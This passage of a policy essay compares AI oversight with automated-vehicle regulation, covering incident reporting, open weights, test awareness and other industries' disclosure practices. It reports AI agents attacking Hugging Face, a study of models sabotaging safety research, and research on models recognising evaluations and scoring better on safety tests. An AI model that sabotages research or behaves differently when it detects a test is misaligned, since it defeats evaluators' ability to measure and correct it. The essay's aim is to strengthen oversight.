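If a carmaker doesn't report a serious crash, NHTSA may still hear about it from the victim, the police or an insurer. But a person who receives a fraudulent email can't tell whether a model wrote it, or which one. If a model sabotages an experiment on its developer's servers, there may be no outside victim to complain.

Public databases of AI incidents mostly record what journalists notice. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found only two databases that tried to collect AI harms of every kind, and both relied on people sending in media reports. By September 2023, one held 2,813 reports of 547 incidents, about five per incident. It had repeated coverage of visible incidents but could not include any that no outsider had seen.

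This weakens mandatory incident reporting more than any other tool, because a state has few independent records it can use to detect when a developer fails to report an incident. That makes an auditor who can search the developer's logs more valuable. Even then, AI may be reading the logs instead of people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside the company. Staff may struggle to verify that this oversight works.

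Cyberattacks are a partial exception because the victim has its own logs, as Hugging Face did. States could invite reports from companies that find an AI agent in their systems, and officials could then compare those reports with the developers' reports.

### No bounded task or place of use

A robotaxi only drives, and its maker specifies the roads and weather in which it may operate. A general-purpose model may be used for tasks as different as repairing a company's software and advising a patient. No certificate or system card could cover every use, so the public learns less from self-certification of a model than of a car. Exposure is also harder to define, because a request for a recipe and a week of unsupervised programming are hardly comparable units.

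In IEEE Spectrum, former NHTSA adviser Missy Cummings gives reasons to doubt that this difference is so large. A car can behave differently on the same stretch of road when the angle of the sun changes, much as a language model may answer differently when someone reorders the words of a question. Engineers did not foresee "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of two Tesla models.

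A narrow task does not make every failure predictable, but the owners whose cars braked for no reason knew at once that the cars had failed. When a model gives legal advice or redesigns a database, an expert may need hours to decide whether it failed.

Testers can at least estimate how much they have missed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) shows how to calculate, after each output, an upper limit on the chance that the next one will contain a substantially different kind of failure. The limit remains valid however often testers check it, so they can use it to decide when to stop testing.

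The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. If 1,000 test runs reveal 20 kinds of failure that each appear only once, the chance that the next run will reveal another new kind is about 2%. A developer could publish such an estimate in its system card, alongside the failures it found. But the estimate would apply only to work resembling the tests, and customers will find other uses.

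### Harm before release

An AI model can cause harm before its release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on an unreleased model, so a system card published at its release would have come after the attack. Experimental cars can also hurt people, as Uber's did in Tempe, but a car has to be on a road to hit a member of the public, and California requires a permit to test automated vehicles on public roads. Developers in the United States need no permit to train a model or use it internally.

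In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would try to sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Such sabotage is another risk that can arise before release, because it could leave later models with weaker safeguards before any customer had used them.

Disclosure tied to a product launch is therefore less useful for AI. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers tell the government about current and upcoming training runs. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state of California summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but it doesn't require them to announce when they start using a new one.

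Developers could reasonably object that they run many experiments that produce nothing useful, and that early notices would reveal their plans. A rule could cover only very large training runs and models that can act on the company's own systems, and the state could keep the notices confidential.

### Weights that cannot be recalled

NHTSA can order a carmaker to fix a dangerous vehicle, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a copy, change it and run it privately. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes these models as having "no undo button". The European Commission could order a provider to withdraw such a model from the market, but this would not remove the copies people already had.

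Publishing a model's weights weakens recalls most, because the developer cannot take the model away from someone misusing it. It also weakens incident reporting, because the developer doesn't have the logs of people who run their own copies, though an incident report may still help others prepare. Both problems also arise if someone steals the weights and publishes them.

Open-weight models also trail the most capable closed ones by only 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. In August 2025, OpenAI tested its open-weight model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model. Other developers' open models did about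 as well, so OpenAI's release may have added little to the danger. But each developer can use that argument to justify the next release.

Developers that publish weights should therefore do more testing beforehand and disclose more of the results. The Singapore document recommends retraining a model for harmful purposes before release, to see what an attacker could make it do. Removing dangerous material from the training data is currently the hardest safeguard for attackers to undo, so developers should state in the system card whether they did it.

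Publishing weights also helps transparency. Independent researchers can run the model without the developer's permission, repeat the developer's tests and publish what they find, whereas the developer of a closed model can refuse them access.

### Models that recognise a test

Cars have behaved differently under test too. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls until the test ended. Volkswagen's engineers programmed the cars to cheat, whereas a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

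*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 on this problem. Needham and colleagues found that frontier models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance. Abdelnabi and Salem found that altering the internal signals associated with awareness of being tested changed how readily models complied with harmful requests.

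But a model can detect a test without behaving differently, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on whether this awareness changes behaviour as mixed. Aranguri and Bloom found that models behaved more safely when they wrote that they might be in a test. In one model, Kimi K2.5, this awareness caused more refusals on a safety benchmark. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted remarks about being tested into the written reasoning of open-weight models and found only a limited effect.

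Schoen and colleagues trained models on invented documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored better on safety tests without mentioning a test, so a developer who searches a model's reasoning for the word "test" and finds nothing still can't rule out that knowledge of evaluations raised its score.

The previous differences make system cards and outside evaluations more important, but test awareness weakens both. It can also make a large number of clean results misleading. Kaur notes that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever its input looks like a test, more tests add little evidence, because the same strategy produces all the results.

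Evaluators can try to make their tests more realistic. The UK AISI has built a tool that simulates the environments in which models are used, and Souly and colleagues measured whether models could tell its simulations from actual use. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have "white-box" access, which would let them examine and alter a model's internal workings. They could then suppress the model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changed.

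Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring exhaust from cars on ordinary roads. AI developers can compare test results with samples from real use, although reading customers' conversations raises privacy problems that measuring exhaust does not. System cards should include this comparison, or at least report how often the model appeared to recognise a test.

### Findings that are dangerous to publish

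Outsiders such as Koopman could find flaws in Tesla's safety comparisons because Tesla had published its figures. They can't do the same for a test of whether an AI model could help someone make biological weapons if the developer, with good reason, withholds the questions and answers. Public disclosure is therefore a weaker check on the most dangerous AI capabilities than on crash rates.

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed sharing this information among a limited group. Government would receive everything, including commercially sensitive details about training. Independent experts and other developers would receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards, but developers would see other companies' information only if they contributed their own. Several informed people could then challenge a developer's conclusion without anyone publishing instructions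 that could be misused, although each additional recipient could leak them.

A duty to disclose test results may discourage developers from testing rigorously, because a company can't report a dangerous capability that it never looked for. Lawmakers would have to require the tests as well as the results, or the most careful developer would have the most to disclose.

### Where AI is easier to oversee

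An evaluator running 1,000 copies of a model at once could finish 30,000 one-hour trials in 30 hours. If none failed, it could be 95% confident that the model fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 trials of that kind. Robotaxi companies also run huge numbers of simulations, but the simulations have to imitate pedestrians, weather and worn tyres. A programming agent can work on real software during a test, so the test can be much closer to its ordinary job.

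The result would be far stronger evidence about one specific danger than a carmaker could gather on the road in the same time. But it would not establish a catastrophe rate per system-year, because nobody can list every situation the model will encounter.

Investigators can also rerun an incident, and government evaluators can test a model before the public uses it, as the UK AISI did with GPT-6 Astra. If they find a fault in a closed model, the developer can correct every copy without the garage visits that a car recall can require. These advantages favour outside evaluation and investigation over public incident counts, as long as outsiders have access to the model.

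### Would another industry be a better model?

Aviation has the strongest record of learning from failure. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, agencies spent two years and an estimated $40 million searching for the wreckage. Issues in Science and Technology reports that aviation authorities then required new stall training for airline pilots worldwide, and Airbus replaced the speed sensors on all its A330s and A340s. The AI industry has no comparable way to turn one company's failure into a requirement for the rest.

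Airlines became safe over many decades, largely by investigating crashes. Fatal accidents fell from about 100 per 100 million miles in the late 1920s to 0.1 in the 1970s. Society can't learn to prevent AI-assisted pandemics by going through a series of them. Aviation is a good example of how to share lessons and report near misses, but it is much less help in deciding whether a new kind of AI model is safe enough to release.

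Medicine deals with that decision more directly. Kaur recounts that regulators once accepted small trials with no observed harm as evidence that a drug was safe. After disasters such as thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, they began to require trials large enough to support the claim, with the plan registered in advance. AI evaluators could adopt both requirements now. Beyond those requirements the comparison is weaker, because a drug has a stated use and dose, its chemistry doesn't change every few months, and it can't detect that it is being tested.

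Kolt and colleagues point out that financial regulators get privileged access to new products so they can judge the likely effects on consumers. Confidential, continuous supervision would suit AI models that developers use internally and findings too dangerous to publish. But the public has to trust supervisors whose work it rarely sees, and the New York Fed's experience shows that supervisors can become too deferential.

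Cybersecurity is the closest match for deliberate misuse. Researchers commonly report a flaw privately and publish it after the company has had time to fix it. Dixon and Frase found that the US government had moved from voluntary standards towards mandatory incident reporting in some areas. But delaying publication depends on someone being able to fix the flaw, and nobody can patch every copy of an open-weight model.

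Lawmakers could combine practices from several industries, such as lesson-sharing in aviation, trial design in medicine, confidential supervision in finance and delayed publication in cybersecurity. Automated driving is still the better guide to what happens when companies release, without prior approval, software that keeps changing and publish their own statistics about its safety.

A more basic objection is that it is too early to copy another industry's rules. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues argue in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and many safety practices are still new. They would start with broad principles, have regulators and third parties closely watch how developers apply them, and add more specific rules over time. The outdated foot-brake requirement for cars supports their caution about detailed rules.

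That is a strong argument against copying another industry's pass marks or test procedures, but a weaker one against requiring developers to keep logs, report incidents and give evaluators access. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have too little information and that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. Regulators following their plan would therefore need disclosure from the start to learn which rules to write later.
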